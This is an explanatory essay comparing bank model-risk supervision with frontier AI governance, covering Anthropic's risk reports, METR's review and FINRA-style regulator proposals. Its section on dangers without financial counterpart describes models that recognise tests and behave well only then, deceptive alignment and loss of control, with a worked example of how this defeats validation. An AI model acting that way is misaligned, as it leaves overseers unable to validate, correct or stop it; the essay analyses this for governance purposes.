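NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 groups risk work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST intends governance to run through the other three. The framework is fairly general, so NIST put more specific suggestions in an online companion, the Playbook, where the bank guidance appears.

*Govern*, the governance chapter of NIST's Playbook, draws on guidance from bank regulators. It lists SR 11-7 as a reference for its advice on risk tolerance, documentation, staff roles and the responsibility of executives. For inventories of AI systems, it refers readers to the relevant page of the OCC's 2021 booklet for bank examiners and notes that inventories are common in traditional model risk management. It also advises companies to put testing and development under separate managers.

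NIST describes effective challenge as a cultural practice in which experts question important design decisions and have enough authority and stature to force changes. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge also depended on the challengers having the right incentives. NIST covers incentives elsewhere in the chapter, where it recommends policies to prevent conflicts of interest. It suggests effective challenge partly for organisations too small to set up three lines of defence. NIST's 2022 guidance on bias, which Burt and Hall of bnh.ai helped write, contains the same allowance for small organisations and is probably the source of the passage.

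NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. A frontier AI company could therefore keep an inventory, go without independent testers, and still truthfully claim to have used the Playbook. The citations show that NIST borrowed from bank supervisors, but not that any frontier company did.

### Three lines at an AI company

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made a more detailed proposal in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He wanted AI developers to adopt the *three lines model*, which many banks use to divide up risk work. The first line runs the business and manages the risks it creates. The second line advises and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors.

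The origins of the three lines of defence model are unclear. The Basel Committee suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in a paper by the economist Roman Kräussl or a report by the British financial regulator. It became popular after the 2008 financial crisis, when supervisors began recommending it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used it, as did 96% of those at financial institutions. Schuett found no public sign that large technology companies or AI research labs had adopted it.

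Suppose a lab wants to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Under Schuett's proposal, the senior researcher in charge of the project is responsible for having the model tested and for reducing the risk, and ultimately answers to a single executive. A risk team under a chief risk officer asks whether the tests were hard enough. Internal auditors then check whether the risk team saw all the results or only the reassuring ones, and report their findings to the board.

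Schuett advised against giving the second line's work to a lab's existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. The advice is debatable, since those teams probably understand the dangers best at many labs, but a safety researcher who helped build a safeguard is badly placed to challenge it.

He also collected financial writers' criticisms of the model. People in the first line may earn more by taking risks than by reducing them, while those in the second may lack the independence or skill to object. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya, who studied the model in banks, summed up another common complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

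There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, only studies of internal audit. One, based on a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. Their perceptions may not match the actual change in risk. Schuett concluded that the model could plausibly help, and that most of the benefit would depend on how a company implemented it.

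### What internal auditors could check

Schuett's later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), concentrates on the third line, internal audit. This is a team that is independent of senior management and assesses whether the company's risk management works. Its head tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report of how large a risk is.

Schuett gave four reasons why a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities might mislead it. The developer might not test for the right ability, and laboratory results might not carry over to the outside world. The people who run the tests often built the model themselves, and they have an incentive to play down bad results. Most tests examine what a model does but not why, so they could fail if a model learned to deceive its testers. Auditors could question how the developer chose its tests and sit in on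 discussions of the results.

They could also check whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework. In early frameworks, companies committed to pausing development if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Incentives like this are why validators under SR 11-7 were supposed to have no stake in the result.

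Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can spot ineffective practices. The last limit may be the hardest to fix, because few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices in establishing internal audit. An audit can cover the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the company's governance. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss roughly two out of three releases.

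The auditors could be employees, outside specialists or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues saw advantages in the mixture, with an employee in charge who can decide which outsiders see what. Auditors do better work when they see more technical information, but each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft. Bank validators have a milder version of this problem, since a stolen credit model is embarrassing but can't help anyone build a weapon.

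A failure at Anthropic shows what such an audit might catch. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in its contractors' exchanges with its models. An audit of the model could have found that the filters worked perfectly. Only an audit of the surrounding systems would have checked whether they were on everywhere, and a quarterly one might have found the gap within three months. The auditors would still have had to think of checking the contractors' exchanges. Knight Capital's compliance staff, for example, had confirmed that their listed controls worked but had not asked what the list left out.

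### The EU Code and two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to putting the three lines into law. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Under Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to assign four kinds of responsibility. Some managers own the risks that their work creates. Other managers support and monitor the risk owners, and must not also run the research or products that create the risks. Somebody provides assurance that the whole process is adequate, and a board or similar body oversees everything.

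The Code sets out the three lines of defence plus a board, though it does not use that name. Gomez and colleagues point out that assessment results must reach the board, but that companies can decide how to organise the assurance. Like Britain's senior-manager rules, the Code ties responsibilities to particular people, but it doesn't provide for personal fines.

In his 2022 paper, Schuett thanks Markus Anderljung, also of the Centre for the Governance of AI, for comments. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of the expert group that drafted the Code's rules on internal governance. He therefore knew the proposal, but this doesn't prove that he brought it into the Code, because the three lines were already familiar to anyone who had worked on company governance. The Code probably borrowed from Schuett's work, but this is not fully documented.

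In the AI Act, a *systemic risk* is one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This differs from systemic risk in finance, where trouble spreads through the financial system.

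A risk can be systemic in one sense but not the other. If ten lenders rely on the same faulty credit model, the risk is systemic in the financial sense, but the act's rules for general-purpose models don't apply because a credit model does only one job. The risk that a chatbot helps one person start an epidemic is systemic under the act, even if no bank is affected. A fault in a language model that fifty banks use could be systemic in both senses.

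The difference is clearer in the Code, which lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. No one has shown a link between the act's definition and the financial one. The EU's 2022 law on online platforms already used "systemic risks" for harms such as the spread of illegal content, and is at least as likely a source.

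### Bank validation beside Anthropic's risk report

Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes reports that assess how dangerous its models are, both those it sells and those it has not released. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covers February to July. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed parts of these reports. The process can be compared to the model validation that SR 11-7 described for banks.

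| Step | Bank under SR 11-7 | Anthropic in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to cover | An inventory of all models | Released and unreleased models, with most attention to the riskiest |
| Name the danger | Errors, and use for the wrong purpose or population | Misalignment, automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons |
| Justify the design | Theory, published research and relevant data | A series of claims, each with its own evidence |
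| Test before use | Loans held back from fitting, extreme inputs | Tests of abilities and behaviour, and a review before internal use |
| Watch it in use | Data checks, overrides, back-testing | Monitors that search records of internal use, and blocks on some actions |
| Get an independent check | Validators with no stake in the result | METR's reviews, and one by Claude |
| Respond to a failure | Reject the model or restrict its use | Add safeguards; the 2023 policy also promised a pause if they fell short |

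The steps are quite similar, but no document shows that Anthropic took them from banks, and any careful engineer might arrive at a similar list. Banks and Anthropic differ most in how they justify the design. A bank can defend a scorecard variable by variable, but Anthropic can't do this for a language model. It argues instead from eight claims about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Another is that if it has, the company's safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

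The answer depends heavily on what such phrases mean. If "very unlikely" meant 5% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance that such a model exists and the safeguards fail would be 5% × 40%, or 2%. If the phrases meant 1% and 70%, it would be 0.3%, about a seventh as much. A bank's forecast default rate leaves less room for interpretation, and the bank can compare it with actual defaults within a year.

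Anthropic's report also includes a review by its own model, Claude, which is far from an independent validator of its maker's models. Claude may well catch a mistake in the argument, but if it had the kind of misalignment the report addresses, a favourable review would provide no assurance.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models now scored too close to the maximum on its best tests for the results to be very informative. A bank would have to replace a validation test that no longer distinguished good models from bad ones.

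In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still left cyberattacks out of its main list of dangers. He also observed that the company had replaced simple definitions of its risk thresholds with more detailed ones. Banks also choose many of their own thresholds, but an examiner can ask a bank why it moved a threshold just as its model was approaching it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

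One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Such a speed-up could leave less time to notice that a model is dangerous before the next one replaces it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first report on this subject did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the level of risk.

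METR had much closer access to the evidence in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

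Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

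Press coverage left out some of these qualifications. AP (2026) opened its report by stating that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Eamonn Moran had similarly made Brainard's 2018 speech sound firmer than it was.

METR also compared the August risk report with a private version. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close Anthropic was to an important figure.

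In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

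Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and indicate where they mattered. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

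Publishing details of the acceleration could worsen the risk METR was measuring if those details helped competitors accelerate too. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence it merely found embarrassing, and readers have no way to tell the difference. METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Bank supervision is no more open, because US examiners' findings about individual banks are generally confidential. But examiners can demand documents and order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, whereas METR depends on an invitation. In October, for instance, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, but a reviewer who wants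 to be invited back may be careful about what it writes.

METR has the skill that SR 11-7 calls for in effective challenge, and its incentives are fairly good because it took no money. Its influence is harder to judge. SR 11-7 suggested checking whether a bank had a record of changing models after its validators objected. Anthropic's announcement about the threshold is consistent with such influence, though the company gave a different reason.

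### Dangers with no counterpart in finance

Four ideas in these frameworks have no real equivalent in what financial supervisors and lawyers proposed between 2015 and 2021. A few financial texts mentioned related worries (the Financial Stability Board cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an annex), but none required firms to test for or prevent them.

Financial rules set many thresholds, usually for money or size, such as a cap on a trading program's position. A *dangerous capability threshold* depends instead on what a model could do, whoever uses it, for example whether it could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted policies based on such thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs,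 a documented case of borrowing from biology rather than finance.

Brainard's warning about AI-written phishing was the closest financial counterpart to the risk of weapons misuse, but she made no demands of companies that build AI tools, such as the frontier companies. Much of the frontier companies' thinking about misuse goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, and to experiments in 2023 on whether chatbots could help people plan biological attacks.

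The third danger is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bostrom described an extreme version in 2014, in which an AI cooperates while weak and turns on people once it is strong. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors explained how training might produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

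A model that can recognise tests would undermine validation in a way that SR 11-7 did not anticipate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate, and running more tests would only make them more confident in the wrong number. A credit model can fail on new borrowers, but it can't detect that a validator is testing it on old loans and change its forecasts in response.

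The fourth, *loss of control*, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that its usefulness depended on its staying under control. His argument also underlies the concern about automated AI research. European trading rules require firms to be able to stop a program, but were written on the assumption that the program won't try to prevent this.

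### Why a quiet record proves little

Outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares its forecasts with what happened, works well for loans because defaults are common. The hypothetical bank in the worked example needed only 10,000 loans to discover that its forecasts were too low. A frontier AI company can't check its forecasts of catastrophes this way because it would have to wait for a few hundred to happen.

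Suppose there are two equally plausible views of a company's safeguards. On one, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year, and on the other it is 0.1%. Three years pass without one. The probability of this is 0.9³, or 73%, if the pessimists are right and 99.7% if the optimists are, so the chance that the pessimists are right falls only from 50% to

0.729 / (0.729 + 0.997) = 42%

After ten quiet years it would still be 26%. Ruling out even a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years.

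The calculation is also too generous because it assumes that the risk stays the same. If a company replaces its main model several times a year, most of its safe record comes from models it no longer uses. That record may be very weak evidence about the newest model's risk if that model is much more capable.

Banks also have too little data to check their estimates of rare losses. Under the Basel Committee's formula for credit risk, a bank's capital should cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, and no bank's records go back that far. Supervisors responded with stress tests and with minimum requirements that apply whatever the bank's own model predicts. The closest equivalent for a frontier company would be safeguards that it keeps in place even when a model appears harmless in its tests.

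A company can still learn from events that happen often. It can plant examples of misbehaviour in its records and count how many its monitors catch, or log every hour a filter was off. Eleven months without bioweapon filters would be a serious failure by that measure, even if none of the contractors asked a dangerous question.

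## Proposals for a finance-style regulator of frontier AI

METR reviews Anthropic by invitation and cannot fine the company or delay a model's release. During 2026, officials, executives and researchers proposed stronger arrangements, many of them copied from finance. These proposals mostly borrowed the design of institutions, such as who must join, who pays and who can punish. The usual template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US stockbrokers.

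### How FINRA works

Congress allowed brokers to form self-regulatory associations in 1938, and since 1983 it has required almost every broker that deals with the public to join one. FINRA took its present form in 2007 and has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund it. Because membership is compulsory, a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public.

FINRA writes detailed rules, for example on what a broker must learn about a customer before recommending an investment. The SEC publishes these rules for comment, and most cannot take effect until the SEC approves them. FINRA's examiners inspect member firms. If they find violations, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

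In June 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly because programs with little human supervision had approved customers to trade options. Some of these customers were under 21 but claimed more than three years' experience trading options, which means they would have had to start as minors. FINRA could show that Robinhood had failed to supervise the programs without explaining how they worked.

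### The plan reported in July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

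Three days later Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but the president had not yet. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do about AI companies whose shares were not yet publicly traded.

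The plan was partly a response to complaints about improvised regulation. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at officials' request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A permanent body with written standards would at least be more predictable.

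Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026). The latest accounts, from late September, still describe it as stalled.

A weaker federal process went ahead. An executive order of 2 June told several agencies to develop a classified way of assessing models' hacking abilities and to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In August companies reviewed a draft of the resulting voluntary framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Nobody outside the process could therefore check what an AI company was supposed to do, whereas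 FINRA's rules are public and a customer can check what a broker has to do.

In September, Bessent said the government would not be a liability shield for AI companies, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). An official tester could unintentionally become a partial shield if a company told a court that its model had passed. Bessent's own role also became less certain three days after Pringle's article, when Trump announced that Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become his "AI czar", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). Trump said he would appoint an AI adviser but gave no details.

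### The companies' own authority

With the federal plan stalled, the largest companies began work on their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the body's tentative name and a target date of the end of 2026 or early 2027.

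*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 (in Chinese), gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that the centre had enough resources.

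李 also reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the federal version. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The industry authority therefore looks more like a substitute for a plan the government could not agree on than an escape from regulation, though the companies still gain from writing the first draft of the standards.

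| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Federal plan reported in July | Companies' own authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Almost every broker that deals with the public | Volunteers at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Not reported | Undecided |
| Government overseer | SEC | Federal government | SEC | None |
| Who pays | Members | Mostly industry | Undecided | Not reported |
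| Main check | Inspections of firms | Tests before release | Undecided | Standards for tests and audits |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release, once participation is compulsory | Not reported | Not set out |

The authority would therefore lack compulsory membership and an overseer backed by law, two features that give FINRA its power. A company that disliked a finding could presumably leave. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so a dangerous model from a non-member might never be tested.

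### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require outside evaluators of AI models to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

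Both provisions are looser than their equivalents in broking, where a person generally has to register and pass an exam before selling securities. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote a 2023 proposal with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield for governments to license and audit private regulators of AI. The bill does not contradict that proposal, because evaluators have a narrower job than regulators. But if evaluators don't need licences, a company could more easily hire one known for being lenient.

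The rule on blocking a model matters more because it determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose tests before release suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be trying. In the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, the company would have to pass the review before releasing the model. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which might be impossible until someone had started making a weapon.

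A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary orders, and after June Anthropic had reason to want that protection. Under a lower standard, such as a substantial risk of catastrophe, companies could get the same hearing and officials could act sooner. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

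### Bank buffers for AI developers

A different proposal borrows from the rules on the capital that banks must hold against losses. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have been able to demand an extra layer of capital when lending grows unusually fast, because fast lending often precedes large losses. The Basel Committee's guide for this *countercyclical buffer* uses the gap between the ratio of credit to national income and its long-run trend:

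buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8, for gaps between 2 and 10 percentage points

If the gap is 6 points, the guide suggests a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with €10 billion of risk-weighted loans would need another €125 million of capital. Regulators can depart from the guide, but they have to explain their decisions.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposed an equivalent for the AI systems that frontier companies use internally, where the most capable versions often appear first. The extra layer would consist of safeguards instead of money, such as tighter network isolation, fewer tools for the model, slower deployment and more independent audits. The proposal starts with a score for each model:

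compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1. A model gets 1 for autonomy if it is as autonomous as any system the industry has produced, and 1 for reach if it affects as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed model. Mehta then adds up the scores of the most important companies' models. The growth rate of this total is the core of a *capability surge index*, which serves the same purpose as the credit gap.

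The invented figures below show the index at work for three companies, with compute in arbitrary units.

| Company | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 5 | 12 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 6 |
| B | 8 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 4 | 10 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 6 |
| C | 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| Total | 10 | 15 |

Suppose the government coordinator treats growth above 25% in a quarter as a surge. The total has risen by 50%, so the coordinator must decide publicly whether to tighten safeguards at all three companies. Company A's own score has risen by only 20%, so the quarter may have looked unremarkable to the company. When growth slows, the coordinator can relax the extra safeguards, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government.

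The formula doesn't register an industry-wide rise in autonomy, which is the situation it is meant for. Suppose all three companies keep the same compute and reach but make their agents twice as autonomous. Company A's agent is still the most autonomous in the industry, so it still scores 1.0, and the other two keep the same fractions of that score. The total stays at 10. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to shift with the industry, and would supplement the total with results on standard agent tasks and tests for dangerous capabilities, which might reveal the change. A fixed scale for autonomy would be a more direct solution, though someone would have to extend it as agents improved.

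Another trigger doesn't depend on the formula. If the same method of bypassing safeguards works on models at two or more companies within a reporting period, the coordinator treats it as a sign of shared weakness. Each company might see only a minor incident, but the coordinator could warn the rest of the industry before anyone tried the method on their models.

The proposal also includes a measure of how thoroughly people have tried to break a model. It weights each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access. Under the provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1.0 and an hour with only ordinary outside access counts as 0.2. This gives companies a reason to grant outside testers more access, but careless testing earns as much credit as careful testing unless someone also checks the work.

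### Members who pay for their own regulator

A long-standing objection to self-regulation is that the member firms end up controlling the regulator. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has an interest in saying this because Cohere competes with those companies, but Google would find it easier than Cohere to afford expensive tests.

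FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, is an example of regulatory capture. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The AI companies' authority would have no overseer like the SEC to step in.

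The Council on Foreign Relations article compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before 2008. FINRA now tries to limit its members' influence by giving public governors more board seats than industry governors, but some public governors may develop conflicts of interest. The article proposes that industry money pay only for shared testing tools, while neutral funders pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested".

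This separation seems particularly important for AI because there are few companies to regulate. FINRA can lose a member without much effect on its budget. If three companies each paid a third of an AI authority's costs and one left, the authority would have to dismiss a large part of its staff, so any of them could pressure it by threatening to leave.

Graham Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026, objected to the model because of self-regulation's record in financial crises. The clearest warning against a voluntary scheme is an SEC programme that, from 2004, let the largest US investment banks choose to have the SEC supervise their whole groups. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch all took part. In 2008, Lehman failed and the other two had to be sold in a hurry. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" when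 he closed the programme that September.

Defenders of the companies' authority can reply that compulsory government supervision also failed. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, oversaw both the insurer AIG and Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a government agency would be enough, but it does not justify an authority that would be both voluntary and unsupervised.

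*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes that frontier companies jointly own an insurer, which would enforce safety standards and review incidents. Each company could then lose money if another was careless, which would give it a motive to prevent that carelessness. FINRA's members mostly lack this motive. But like the fear of being sued, it is weakest for the largest disasters.

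### How much power a private body can have

Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who had questioned the AI kill switch, examined the constitutional problem in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He finds a serious case for delegating regulation to private experts, because the government knows less about AI than the companies do and writes rules slowly. But he warns that advocates may not fully acknowledge self-regulation's recurring failures and the constitutional barriers to it.

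US courts generally let a private body help regulate an industry if a government agency keeps the final say. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set binding terms for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a law that only let producers propose prices to a government commission. FINRA fits the second pattern because the SEC oversees it, but not in everything it does. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision.

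An AI regulator that could ban a model immediately would face a similar challenge. One solution is for the private body to test the model and recommend a ban, and for an agency to decide. Hassabis's thirty-day period might give the agency enough time to decide before a release, but it wouldn't help if a dangerous ability were discovered afterwards. The agency would also need staff who could judge the recommendation, or its review could become a formality. But an agency with such staff would have less reason to delegate the testing.

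A purely private authority avoids most of this problem because it uses no government power, but it may have trouble with competition law. Antitrust authorities normally investigate rivals that agree on when each may release a product, as the three companies would. Courts have often shielded brokers' self-regulation from antitrust claims, but largely because the SEC supervises it. The AI companies would have to keep their standards clearly tied to safety, or ask Congress for protection.

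### No measure comparable to capital

Mehta acknowledges that AI capability has no accounting identity to audit, as a bank examiner does when checking whether assets equal liabilities plus capital. There is also no market that continuously prices the danger of an AI company's models, the way creditors charge a bank more when they think it is getting riskier. A central bank can lend to a bank whose buffers prove too small, but nobody could do anything similar after losing control of an AI system.

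The numbers are also much less settled. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, so a buffer based on such a figure could be negligible or severe. The Council on Foreign Relations article concludes that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and adds that a certificate may soon be wrong if the system keeps changing.

Mehta answers that banks' risk weights are estimates too, and that banks have manipulated them. Regulators responded with output floors. Under the proposal's equivalent, each company would publish its own score beside one calculated from a standard table, and auditors would investigate large differences. This would expose some manipulation but would not show that either score measured the danger. Bank regulators could at least compare risk weights with decades of loan losses. It seems sensible to begin with a voluntary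 pilot and simulated emergencies, as Mehta suggests, and not to let anyone treat a good score as proof of safety.

### What the proposals took from finance

The proposals borrow from financial regulation. Hassabis named FINRA as his model, the companies based their authority on it, and Mehta cites the Basel Committee's capital rules. There is no sign that any of them drew on what supervisors wrote about machine learning between 2015 and 2021. FINRA published a report on AI in the securities industry in June 2020 that covered explainability, biased data and the supervision of models. The accounts of the FINRA-style plans mention FINRA's funding, board and powers, but not that report. The federal draft order might draw on supervisors' earlier work, but it is not public.

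The people involved also provide no documented link. None of those reportedly considered for the top posts at the companies' authority, such as former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, had been a financial supervisor. The nearest connection is Elham Tabassi, who led work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and co-wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article. NIST's Playbook for that framework cites the model risk guidance SR 11-7, but the article's argument against industry funding relies on the example of credit-rating agencies instead.

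The closest resemblance is between Mehta's argument and the Financial Stability Board's 2017 report. Both describe the risk that firms that look separate could fail together because they share data, models or suppliers. Mehta cites a 2011 FSB document on large financial institutions but not the 2017 report. Mehta compares the links between AI companies to loans between banks. Supervisors needed decades of reports from banks before they could measure those loans, and Mehta concedes that nobody can yet measure the links between AI companies.
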